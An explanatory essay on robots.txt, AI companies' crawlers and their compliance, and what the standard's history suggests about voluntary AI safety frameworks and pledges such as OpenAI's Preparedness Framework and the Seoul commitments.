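# What the fate of robots.txt predicts about voluntary AI safety commitments

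## What robots.txt and AI safety commitments ask of a company

robots.txt is a short public text file in which the owner of a website lists pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Most of those visitors are crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically and follow the links on them to find more. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to collect text for training their models. Nothing in the file stops a crawler. The company that runs it can read the owner's wishes and comply, or fetch the pages anyway.

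AI companies have made similar voluntary promises about their own products. Since 2023, many of the largest have publicly committed to test new models for dangerous abilities, and to add protections or hold a model back if the tests find any. No law required them to make these commitments. Robots.txt is a useful comparison because website owners have relied on it for three decades, while the safety commitments are about three years old.

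### How a crawler reads the file

In 1993 and 1994, according to The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), some robots (crawlers) swamped servers with rapid-fire requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others triggered scripts that performed actions, such as casting a vote. The software engineer Martijn Koster wrote up a remedy, robots.txt, and on 30 June 1994 most of the robot authors on a shared mailing list agreed to it. Koster acknowledged that it was "not enforced by anybody."

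In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version of robots.txt as RFC 9309. Koster wrote the document, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), with Illyes and two other Google employees, and the procedure it sets out is short.

A crawler first requests the file, which is always at the same address on a site, such as example.com/robots.txt. The file is divided into groups. Each group starts with one or more lines naming a user agent, the name a crawler uses for itself, followed by rules that allow or disallow certain paths. A path is the part of a web address after the site's name. The crawler looks for the group with its own name and, if there is none, uses the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to all other crawlers. It then compares the path of the page it wants with the path in each rule,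 and follows the rule with the longest path that matches the beginning of the page's path. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

Suppose a local newspaper publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/2026/
```

The first two lines apply to any crawler the newspaper has not named. Such a crawler may fetch everything except pages whose address begins with /drafts/.

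The next three lines concern GPTBot, a crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data. The disallow rule is a single slash, which matches every page on the site, and the line below it makes an exception for press releases. Both rules match /press/opening.html, but the longer path takes precedence (/press/ has seven characters and the slash has one), so GPTBot may fetch that page. Only the slash matches /archive/2026/flood.html, so GPTBot may not fetch it.

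The result is different for OAI-SearchBot, the crawler for ChatGPT's search feature, which may fetch the same flood story. Both of its lines match the page, and the longer one, which allows it, takes precedence. The crawler still may not fetch a story from 2019.

The newspaper has also made an easy mistake. It presumably wants to keep every crawler out of its drafts, but its file lets OAI-SearchBot fetch them. A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group, and OAI-SearchBot's group has no line about drafts. The owner would have to repeat the line in that group.

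Under robots.txt, a crawler may generally fetch whatever the site owner has not ruled out. If the site has no robots.txt file, the crawler may fetch anything on it. The exception is a server error, when the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, though it may stop doing so if the error lasts a long time (Koster and colleagues suggest 30 days). The file identifies crawlers by name, and each crawler's operator chooses that name. An owner who has never heard of a particular crawler can therefore refuse it only by refusing every crawler that the file does not name.

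Koster and colleagues write that a crawler that has downloaded the file "MUST follow the parseable rules", with the capital letters that standards writers use for a requirement. This requirement defines what counts as following the standard, but it doesn't make anyone follow it. Their introduction says that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, and adds, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." An owner who wants to keep visitors out needs a password or some other lock. The file can even work against its owner, because anyone can read the line about /drafts/ and learn that the newspaper keeps drafts online.

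### Three kinds of AI crawler

An AI company may want the same page for several purposes, and the larger companies run a separate program for each. A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collects pages to train AI models. A search crawler, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, collects pages for an index that a search engine or AI assistant later draws on. A user-triggered fetcher, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, loads a page when a person asks the assistant something.

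The purposes matter to the site owner because refusing each one has different consequences. On its page for site owners, OpenAI treats a disallow rule for GPTBot as a sign that the site's content should not be used in training. The newspaper loses no readers by blocking that crawler. If it blocks OAI-SearchBot, it will not appear in the answers ChatGPT gives from search results, though it may still appear there as a plain link. Owners can set the two rules independently, and if a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may use a single visit for both purposes.

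The companies differ on user-triggered fetchers. OpenAI says that because a person triggers each visit by ChatGPT-User, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, runs a matching set of three bots (ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User) and tells site owners that all of them honour robots.txt, including the one that acts on a user's question. If the newspaper's file blocked both ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, ChatGPT-User could therefore still fetch its pages while Claude-User did not, and both companies would be following their stated policies.

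Anthropic also treats a rule against ClaudeBot as covering only the site's future material, so the rule doesn't affect pages already collected. Site owners have mostly had to write a separate rule for each crawler, although since 30 October 2026 Anthropic has recognised a general "no AI training" signal in robots.txt files that don't mention ClaudeBot. About 13% of the 668,523 websites in a September 2026 sample had rules that named AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

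### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

Under a typical framework, the company tests a new model for an ability such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It compares the result with a capability threshold, a level it has decided in advance is too dangerous without stronger safeguards. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds those safeguards, or holds the model back if it has none that are good enough.

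OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the chain to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It can count as Critical by finding unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model requires safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones.

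In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra, an unreleased model, had performed so well in tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring alone used roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

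The framework was one cause of the slowdown, but OpenAI was also responding to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls. Still, the episode shows that a company following such a policy gives up training time, which is among the scarcest things an AI developer has.

OpenAI also chose the thresholds, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. Under its framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore both writes the safety framework and decides whether to follow it, whereas with robots.txt the newspaper writes the rule and OpenAI only decides whether to follow it.

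Frameworks vary in how much they promise. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the twelve then in existence in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. These counts date quickly because companies can and do rewrite their frameworks. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic (2026), which calls its policy a "voluntary framework", replaced that version with 3.0 in February. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

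### The two joint pledges

A safety framework binds, at most, the company that wrote it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that some protections do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them. This is a reason for companies to make commitments jointly, which they have done twice on a large scale.

Seven companies made the first commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the announcement preserved in the AI policy archive AGORA, names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of the pledge, which has eight promises. The companies would have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. They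 would share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark sound and images as AI-generated, and publish reports on what each major new model could and could not do. The last two promises were looser. The companies would give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

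Where these commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4. None of the eight required a company to hold a model back. Although the preamble speaks of a duty to make sure products are safe before release, a company could test a model, find it dangerous, report that and release it without breaking any of the commitments. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

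The second pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, went further. The British and South Korean governments announced it on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations had agreed to it, including all seven companies from the White House list and newcomers from outside the United States such as Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If a company could not do so, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

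No promise in either pledge is stronger than that one, but the same document gives each signatory considerable discretion. The company defines its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". It may change its approach as the science develops if it explains why publicly. It may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The document specifies no consequence for a signatory that fails to publish a framework or ignores the one it publishes.

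Under both robots.txt and voluntary AI safety commitments, a company agrees to forgo something it could take. A crawler operator forgoes pages it could easily download, and an AI developer may forgo weeks of training or the release of a model it has already paid to build. Neither arrangement began with a penalty for companies that broke it. Web pages have since become valuable enough to test whether companies will keep following robots.txt, and the question is how much the result can predict about AI safety commitments.

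## Why crawlers obeyed robots.txt and how AI changed the incentives

For most of its history, robots.txt worked because search engines and website owners needed each other. Crawlers copied pages to fill the search engines' indexes, and search links brought visitors to the sites, without either side paying the other.

Site owners and search engines did have disputes. Hardie (2024), in *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions*, recalls that in the early years of the web, owners tagged their pages with descriptions unrelated to the content to draw attention. Search engines came to rely on the content instead. But these owners wanted more attention from search engines, so they had little reason to block the crawlers.

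Search engines also lost very little by obeying robots.txt, because many of the pages that owners disallowed were useless to them. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, give the example of an online calendar, where a crawler can follow links forever. Disallowing the calendar saved the search engine time and reduced the load on the owner's server.

Site owners could also retaliate against crawlers that ignored robots.txt. Hardie, who headed NASA's webmasters' working group in the mid-1990s, says an owner could block the internet addresses a crawler came from, or learn to recognise the crawler and send it blank or garbage pages. He adds that if the crawler took confidential information, its operator might have to answer to a regulator.

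These remedies work best when the operators are few and well known, as the big search engines were. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) describes earlier research on more than 7,500 websites, whose owners tended to give popular search crawlers more access than obscure ones. A search engine with a good reputation therefore had greater access that it could lose.

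### When obedience pays

A small model, of a kind economists use for repeated dealings, shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a crawler visits the same site month after month, and its operator cares only about what it gains. Four quantities matter:

- B is the benefit the operator gets each month from being welcome on the site.
- g is the extra gain each month from also fetching the pages that the owner has disallowed.
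- p is the chance each month that the owner catches the crawler ignoring the file and shuts it out for good.
- d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the operator values a benefit next month compared with the same benefit now.

An operator that always obeys receives B every month. Next month's B is worth d·B today, the following month's is worth d²·B, and so on. These values, including this month's B, sum to B/(1 − d).

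An operator that ignores the file receives B + g this month. With probability 1 − p, the owner doesn't catch the operator, which is then in the same position next month. If V is the total value of ignoring the file, then V = (B + g) + d(1 − p)V, so V = (B + g)/(1 − d(1 − p)).

Obedience pays when B/(1 − d) is at least as large as V. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves a simple condition:

g ≤ d·p·B/(1 − d)

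On the right-hand side, d·B/(1 − d) is what all future months of being welcome are worth today, and p is the chance of losing them. An operator does better to obey as long as the extra pages each month are worth no more than that expected loss.

The numbers below are invented, with d set at 0.9 throughout.

| Benefit of being welcome (B) | Chance of exclusion (p) | Largest g at which obedience still pays |
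|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the first row, an operator gains by ignoring the file only if the disallowed pages are worth more than 45 a month. At exactly 45, obeying and ignoring are both worth 100. In the last row, the threshold is 0.9, a fiftieth as much. If the disallowed pages are worth 5 a month, a self-interested operator obeys the file in the first two rows and ignores it in the other two.

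The model treats each site separately, although a crawler that cheats on one site may hurt its reputation with others. It leaves out lawsuits and engineers who follow a standard because they think they should. It assumes that an owner can block a crawler permanently, which is false if the crawler can return under another name. Companies also don't always act on the incentive it describes.

### Who ignored the file before AI

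Spammers' address harvesters, programs that searched web pages for email addresses, ignored robots.txt long before AI companies wanted those pages. In the model, B is zero for a spammer, who gains nothing from being welcome on a site, so any gain from ignoring the file makes it worthwhile.

Bidder's Edge, a more respectable business, ran a website where shoppers could compare auctions from many sites, and most of its listings came from eBay. eBay used robots.txt to tell unauthorised crawlers to stay away, and when Bidder's Edge kept crawling, eBay blocked more than a hundred of its internet addresses. Bidder's Edge then sent its requests through proxy servers, which hid where the requests came from. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered the company to stop while the case went on, because its crawling was probably a trespass on eBay's computers. eBay knew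 who was ignoring its robots.txt file but had no reliable technical way to keep them out, so it needed a court order to enforce the exclusion.

In April 2017 the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps old copies of web pages, announced that it had stopped following robots.txt on US government and military websites some months earlier and was looking to do the same more widely. It gave a different reason, arguing that site owners had written their rules with search engines in mind and that these rules served an archive badly. When a website closed and a new owner of its address put up a file refusing all crawlers, the Archive's copies of the old site vanished from public view. The Archive still accepted removal requests by email. It reported that the change had caused no problems on the government sites, which suggests that few owners there minded enough to retaliate.

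### Pages became worth more

AI changed g first. The text of ordinary pages had been worth little to anyone but search engines, but AI developers now wanted as much of it as they could get for training. One measure of its value is what companies will pay for it. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with News Corp, the Journal's parent company.

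Crawling also increased. Some of the best public data comes from Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for millions of websites. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) tracked a fixed group of customers so that new customers would not distort the trend. Crawling by search engines and AI companies was 24% higher in June 2025 than a year earlier, though growth slowed to 4% in July. Training accounted for 79% of AI crawling in July, up from 72% a year earlier.

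Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reported in September that automated traffic had since grown to more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites. Most of this traffic is unrelated to AI. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which a search-marketing firm compiled from Cloudflare's public data, attributed 6.3% of requests to AI bots and another 4.0% to crawlers such as Google's that serve both search and AI. The bot-tracking company Known Agents measures a different set of more than 5,000 randomly chosen websites. Deck reports that the company attributes about 34% of page views to bots and classes 29% of those bots as AI-related, or about a tenth of all page views.

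### Fewer visitors came back

A training crawler copies a page, which becomes a small part of a model's training data, but it provides no links that would bring visitors to the site. Search engines have also begun answering questions themselves. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the links in its search results. In 2025, Cloudflare found that Google sent 9% fewer visitors to a group of news sites in March than in January, and 15% fewer in April.

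Lost visitors affect the model indirectly. At first they hurt only the site owner, not the crawler's operator. But an owner who gets no visitors from a crawler has little reason to welcome it. As more owners refuse the crawler, its operator has less access left to lose by misbehaving, so B falls.

The usual measure of the imbalance is the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor its products send back. According to *Explaining crawl-to-referral ratio* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare divides the number of web page requests from all of a company's crawlers by the number of page visits for which the browser names that company's site as the source. The first two columns below come directly from Cloudflare, and the other three come from SEOmator, which downloaded them from Cloudflare.

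| Pages crawled per visitor sent | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The gap between Google and the AI companies is far too wide to be a measurement error, but individual figures need to be read carefully. Cloudflare acknowledged in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that visits from Claude's own app arrive without the browser's note, so Cloudflare doesn't count them and the ratio comes out too high. OpenAI's rise in October 2026 probably has a similar cause. On its own website, SEOmator could also identify ChatGPT's visitors by a tag in the links. Those visits grew by 48% from September to October, while the share that carried the browser's note dropped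 from about half to almost none. The ratio also depends on the date. In *Everyone Is Quoting The Same Number And Getting Different Answers*, Forrester (2026) found published values of the ratio that differed by a factor of 30, though no one had been dishonest.

The table doesn't support the most quoted account of Google's decline either. In May 2025 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told CNBC that a decade earlier Google had crawled two pages for every visitor it sent to websites, and that the number had risen to six by late 2024 and fifteen by that spring. Cloudflare's monthly series does show a ratio between 13 and 23 from March to June 2025, but it was back to 5.4 by July and has stayed near 4 in 2026. Rijo notes that Cloudflare has never reconciled Prince's figures with its published ones.

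Anthropic's ratio fell about 99-fold between January and October 2026. SEOmator attributes the drop to Claude's answers sending readers to the pages they cite. An AI company that runs a search product also needs fresh pages every day, so exclusion would hurt it more than it would hurt a company that only wants one copy for training. Search crawlers' share of AI bots' requests rose from 2.6% in January to 11.6% in October. Something like the old exchange may be returning for those crawlers, but it is still small. In October, Google accounted for 91% of the referrals Cloudflare counted, Claude for 0.4% and ChatGPT for 0.2%.

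### Crawlers became harder to catch

A site owner identifies a crawler mainly by its user agent, which any program can fake. AI crawlers have made this old weakness more serious. In 2024, Hardie cited reports that Anthropic's ClaudeBot ignored robots.txt and changed its internet addresses within Amazon's cloud so often that blocking them didn't last. A year later, Cloudflare found that most leading AI crawlers respected robots.txt and came from addresses their operators had published. Anthropic still lagged in verification, which made it easy for someone else to run a crawler under ClaudeBot's name. An owner who saw "ClaudeBot" fetching a disallowed page could not be sure that Anthropic was responsible.

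Programs that operate a web browser for their user are even harder to detect. They click and scroll much like a person, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that they routinely get past bot filters.

Even after a model is finished, a site owner may be unable to prove that the developer ignored its robots.txt. If the model can repeat a newspaper's article, the developer may have taken it from the newspaper's site against the newspaper's wishes, or from another site that had copied the article and did not disallow crawling. Hardie warns that telling the two apart will be difficult or impossible.

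Site owners also have many more operators to watch. Deck reports that Known Agents tracks over 2,000 AI-related bots. The robots.txt files of 1,000 leading publishers cover an average of 21% of the AI scrapers known to the company, according to its *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard*. Newcomers have an advantage because fewer site owners name their crawlers. In April 2024, websites that refused OpenAI's crawlers supplied 25.9% of the text in the largest sources Longpre and colleagues examined, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.9% for the smaller developer Cohere.

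No one has measured d, the weight that operators give to the future. A young company that may not exist in two years, or that believes it must train a leading model now or never, would plausibly give the future less weight than an established search company does. This would lower the limit further.

Google's position differs from a newcomer's. Site owners can easily recognise its main crawler, but they would lose most of their search visitors if they blocked it. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training, while fewer than 1% block search crawlers. Google has also used pages collected by its search crawler for AI. Owners can refuse model training through a separate robots.txt entry, Google-Extended, but Hardie points out that Google decides which uses the entry covers. In the model, p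 includes owners' willingness to act as well as their ability to detect, and very few owners are willing to act against Google.

### How site owners responded

Website owners began adding rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to their robots.txt files as soon as OpenAI published instructions for blocking it in August 2023. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano counted these rules using the HTTP Archive, which records the contents of millions of websites every month. Almost 125,000 sites had rules for GPTBot by the end of August, 299,000 a month later and 578,000 by November. Some of these rules allow the crawler, so the counts overstate how many sites blocked it.

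Longpre and colleagues measured how much training text the new rules affected. They studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of web text that developers use to train models. Their sample of about 14,000 domains combined the 2,000 largest sources in each collection with 10,000 domains chosen at random from those that appear in all three. For each domain, they retrieved monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model learns from, and called a token restricted if its site entirely refused at least one major AI organisation's crawler.

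In mid-2023 robots.txt restricted about 1% of the tokens in the three collections, and by April 2024 it restricted 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. These figures count a site as restricted even if it blocked only OpenAI and every other company could still crawl it. Terms of service restricted crawling for more of the data than robots.txt did, including 45% of C4. But Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore such terms, and that a site's terms often conflict with its robots.txt.

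News sites kept adding rules after that study ended. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues collected the robots.txt files of more than 3,000 news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reputable. In September 2023, 23% of them refused at least one AI crawler entirely, and by May 2025 nearly 60% did. The average site named 15.5 AI crawlers. Among several hundred sites known for misinformation, only 9.1% refused any. A developer that obeys robots.txt therefore gets a worse selection of news than one that ignores it. For such a developer, g includes the quality of the disallowed pages as well as their number.

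Refusal is less common across the web as a whole. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from a company that sells web-scraping services, examined 11,100 sites and found that 12.7% refused AI crawlers by name, compared with 64% of newspapers. The overall share is close to the 13% in specification.website's much larger sample. Zyte counted another 27.2% of sites as refusing all bots through the asterisk group, but that number looks too high, at least for publishers. In Zyte's separate sample of 100 newspapers, 86% disallowed something in the asterisk group and only 3% disallowed the whole site.

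Many website owners now treat AI training crawlers and search crawlers differently. In October 2026 Cloudflare scanned 4,367 robots.txt files from leading websites, and SEOmator reports that 639 had rules disallowing GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, while 363 had rules allowing it. For OpenAI's search crawler, 292 had rules disallowing it and 332 had rules allowing it. News publishers are less inclined to make an exception for search. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* (2025) found that 79% of top news sites refused training crawlers and 71% also refused crawlers that retrieve pages for AI answers.

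A few publishers now list the crawlers they accept instead of the ones they refuse. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, switched in May 2026. The newspaper's file now disallows every bot except a list of more than 60, including search engines and three OpenAI crawlers covered by its parent company's licensing deal. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers, including Reuters, *The Times* of London and *The Register*, disallow bots by default in this way, according to Deck. A publisher that switches refuses many more bots. When the magazine publisher People Inc. did so, the number it blocked rose from about 2,100 to over 30,000, one of its executives said in Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. People Inc. also blocked the bots technically rather than relying on robots.txt alone.

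A search engine that obeyed a rule about drafts or calendars was rewarded with continued access to the rest of the site. Owners who name AI crawlers seldom offer such a compromise. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that when reputable news sites mention an AI crawler, they bar it from the entire site 98.4% of the time. A crawler barred from a whole site has no permitted access there to lose, so its B in the model is zero for that site, as it was for the address harvesters. If its operator still obeys, the reason must be its reputation, its legal risks or the access it hopes to keep on other sites.

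Publishers that accept only listed crawlers are trying to restore a reward for obeying robots.txt. A company that signs an agreement gains access it could later lose. Alphonse Hardel, who runs content licensing at Reuters, told Digiday that robots.txt is "non-binding" but strengthens the message that a company that wants the pages should talk to the publisher.

### What refusing cost publishers

Blocking crawlers may also reduce a site's readership. Zhao and Berman (2025) tried to measure this in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, using a main sample of 30 newspaper publishers, 24 of which disallowed AI crawlers at some point.

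News traffic was falling anyway, so comparing a publisher's traffic before and after it added a disallow rule would not isolate the rule's effect. Zhao and Berman used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which makes use of publishers having added their rules in different weeks. For each group that added rules in the same week, they calculated how its traffic changed from the week before. They then subtracted the change over the same period at publishers that had not yet added rules or never did. The difference is the estimated effect, provided the groups' traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel. They used only data from before May 2024 to exclude the effect of Google's AI Overviews.

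Weekly visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a publisher disallowed AI crawlers. Estimates from two commercial traffic trackers and a research company's panel of American households, which covers desktop browsing, were all close to that number. The panel contains only people, so the exclusion of bots can't explain the drop it recorded. But its estimate was imprecise, and the true effect on human readers could have been zero.

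Zhao and Berman found that traffic at the publishers that added the rules had not been diverging from traffic at the others beforehand, and that a recent fall in visits did not predict which publishers would add them. They found no comparable drop when they assigned the rules to random weeks instead. In 19 of the 24 cases, the publisher changed nothing else in its robots.txt at the time.

The effect was concentrated among the biggest publishers. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, it was about 7% for the top 50, smaller and statistically insignificant for the next 50, and absent for the rest. It also became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks, though the estimate stayed negative.

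Zhao and Berman suggest that AI assistants mentioned these publishers less often, so fewer readers thought of visiting them directly. The timing fits this explanation poorly. A disallow rule can't remove pages from a model already trained on them, so a drop within six weeks would have to come largely from assistants that look pages up while answering. Zhao and Berman note that such assistants sent few visitors before May 2024. The estimate is reasonable evidence of a short-term loss for large newspapers in 2023 and early 2024, but much weaker evidence about its cause or whether a publisher would suffer the same loss today.

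If large publishers do lose readers when they refuse AI crawlers, the owners of the most valuable pages have a reason not to carry out the threat that obedience depends on. In 2024, some of the publishers that Zhao and Berman tracked removed their disallow rules.

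## How often AI crawlers obey robots.txt

AI companies have more reason to ignore robots.txt than search engines did, but that doesn't show that they do. Website owners can partly check this in their server logs, which normally record the time, page, user agent and internet address of every request. If a crawler's name appears beside a disallowed page, the crawler broke the rule, unless another program was using its name.

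### Crawlers on two test websites

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) built two websites to see which AI crawlers would fetch pages that robots.txt disallowed. One site disallowed all its pages to every crawler through the asterisk group, and the other disallowed all its pages to a list of AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they controlled so that crawlers could find them, and logged every request for six months, from September 2024 to March 2025.

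Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven obeyed robots.txt: OpenAI's GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Amazonbot, Applebot, Meta-ExternalAgent and CCBot. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, which publishes huge collections of web pages that AI developers use for training. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, requested robots.txt but ignored it.

The remaining visitor, OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher ChatGPT-User, visited once and did not request robots.txt. Nobody on the research team had triggered the visit. Liu and colleagues confirmed that it came from an OpenAI address but could not explain it.

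The researchers found no public promise from ByteDance that Bytespider would follow robots.txt, so the crawler violated the standard without breaking a company promise. They found no such promise for Meta-ExternalAgent either, but it obeyed the file. The other six crawlers that obeyed belonged to organisations that had promised to comply. In an accompanying survey of 203 professional artists, most did not trust AI companies to respect robots.txt. They were too pessimistic about the largest companies' training crawlers, at least on the two sites tested.

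In November 2024 Liu and colleagues also asked AI assistants to open the test pages. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both requested robots.txt first and fetched nothing more when it disallowed access. Meta's assistant identified itself by two names that Meta also used when collecting training data, rather than by Meta-ExternalFetcher, the name in the company's documentation. A site owner therefore could not have blocked Meta's collection of training data without also blocking the assistant.

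Compliance was much worse among the apps that other developers had built on ChatGPT and offered in OpenAI's store. Some of these apps fetch web pages through the developer's own servers. Liu and colleagues examined 5,000 leading apps and found 23 separate outside crawlers. Only one obeyed robots.txt. Twenty never requested the file, another usually skipped it, and a programming error kept the last one from fetching it correctly. Small developers like these have little incentive to obey, but it is impossible to tell from a log whether a developer chose to ignore robots.txt or had never heard of it.

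The good results for large companies cover only the crawlers that visited the test sites. Of the 21 real crawlers on the researchers' list, 12 never visited uninvited, including PerplexityBot, from the AI search company Perplexity. The sites also held little besides basic text and images. A company gained almost nothing by taking these pages, so its obeying robots.txt there is weak evidence of how it would treat a newspaper's archive.

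### A rule for one directory

Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, reached a different result for ChatGPT-User. Most of their study concerns what site owners ask for. They collected 582,281 robots.txt files from popular websites in April 2024 and found that about 7% named at least one of 18 AI bots. They also ran several smaller tests of whether companies complied.

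For one of these, they set up a website whose robots.txt allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except one directory. On 28 March 2025 they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. The server log shows that ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and, within the same second, the disallowed page. The server delivered both. According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, site owners could refuse ChatGPT-User in robots.txt.

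In the earlier test, Liu and colleagues disallowed their whole site, and ChatGPT-User left. Cui and colleagues disallowed only part of theirs, so the program may have checked for a full ban without comparing the page's path with the narrower rules. Alternatively, OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT-User in the four months between the tests. One logged visit isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it shows that a rule OpenAI had told site owners to rely on could fail.

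Cui and colleagues also tried to detect fetching without access to a site's logs. In May 2024 they picked five websites that refused ChatGPT-User and wrote 20 questions for each about current prices or rankings. ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 36% on Amazon to 60% on a shop selling security cameras. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT-User had visited the sites, but ChatGPT could have found a film's rating or a camera's price elsewhere. Perplexity answered 56% of the camera shop questions correctly, while assistants from Cohere and You.com got none right. The zeros suggest that these prices were hard to find elsewhere, but they could also mean that the two assistants searched less widely.

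### Disallowed text inside AI models

A server log doesn't show what a company does with a page after downloading it, so Cui and colleagues looked for text from disallowed pages in the models themselves. Models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

The test sentences came from 14 websites, mostly American local news sites and magazines, that refused the AI bots associated with the tested models. Cui and colleagues used Google to discard sentences that also appeared on other sites. They then gave each model one sentence from an article and asked for the next. They scored the answer with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two sentences share in the same order. Identical sentences score 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.83 or higher as memorised.

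They report that closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, had memorised 382 sentences from a pool of 2,622, and that open models, which anyone can download, had memorised 93. Their results table adds up to 305 and 83 instead. Both pairs of totals combine several models, so a sentence that three models reproduced counts three times. Dividing 382 by 2,622 gives 15%, but that is therefore not the share of the pool that was memorised.

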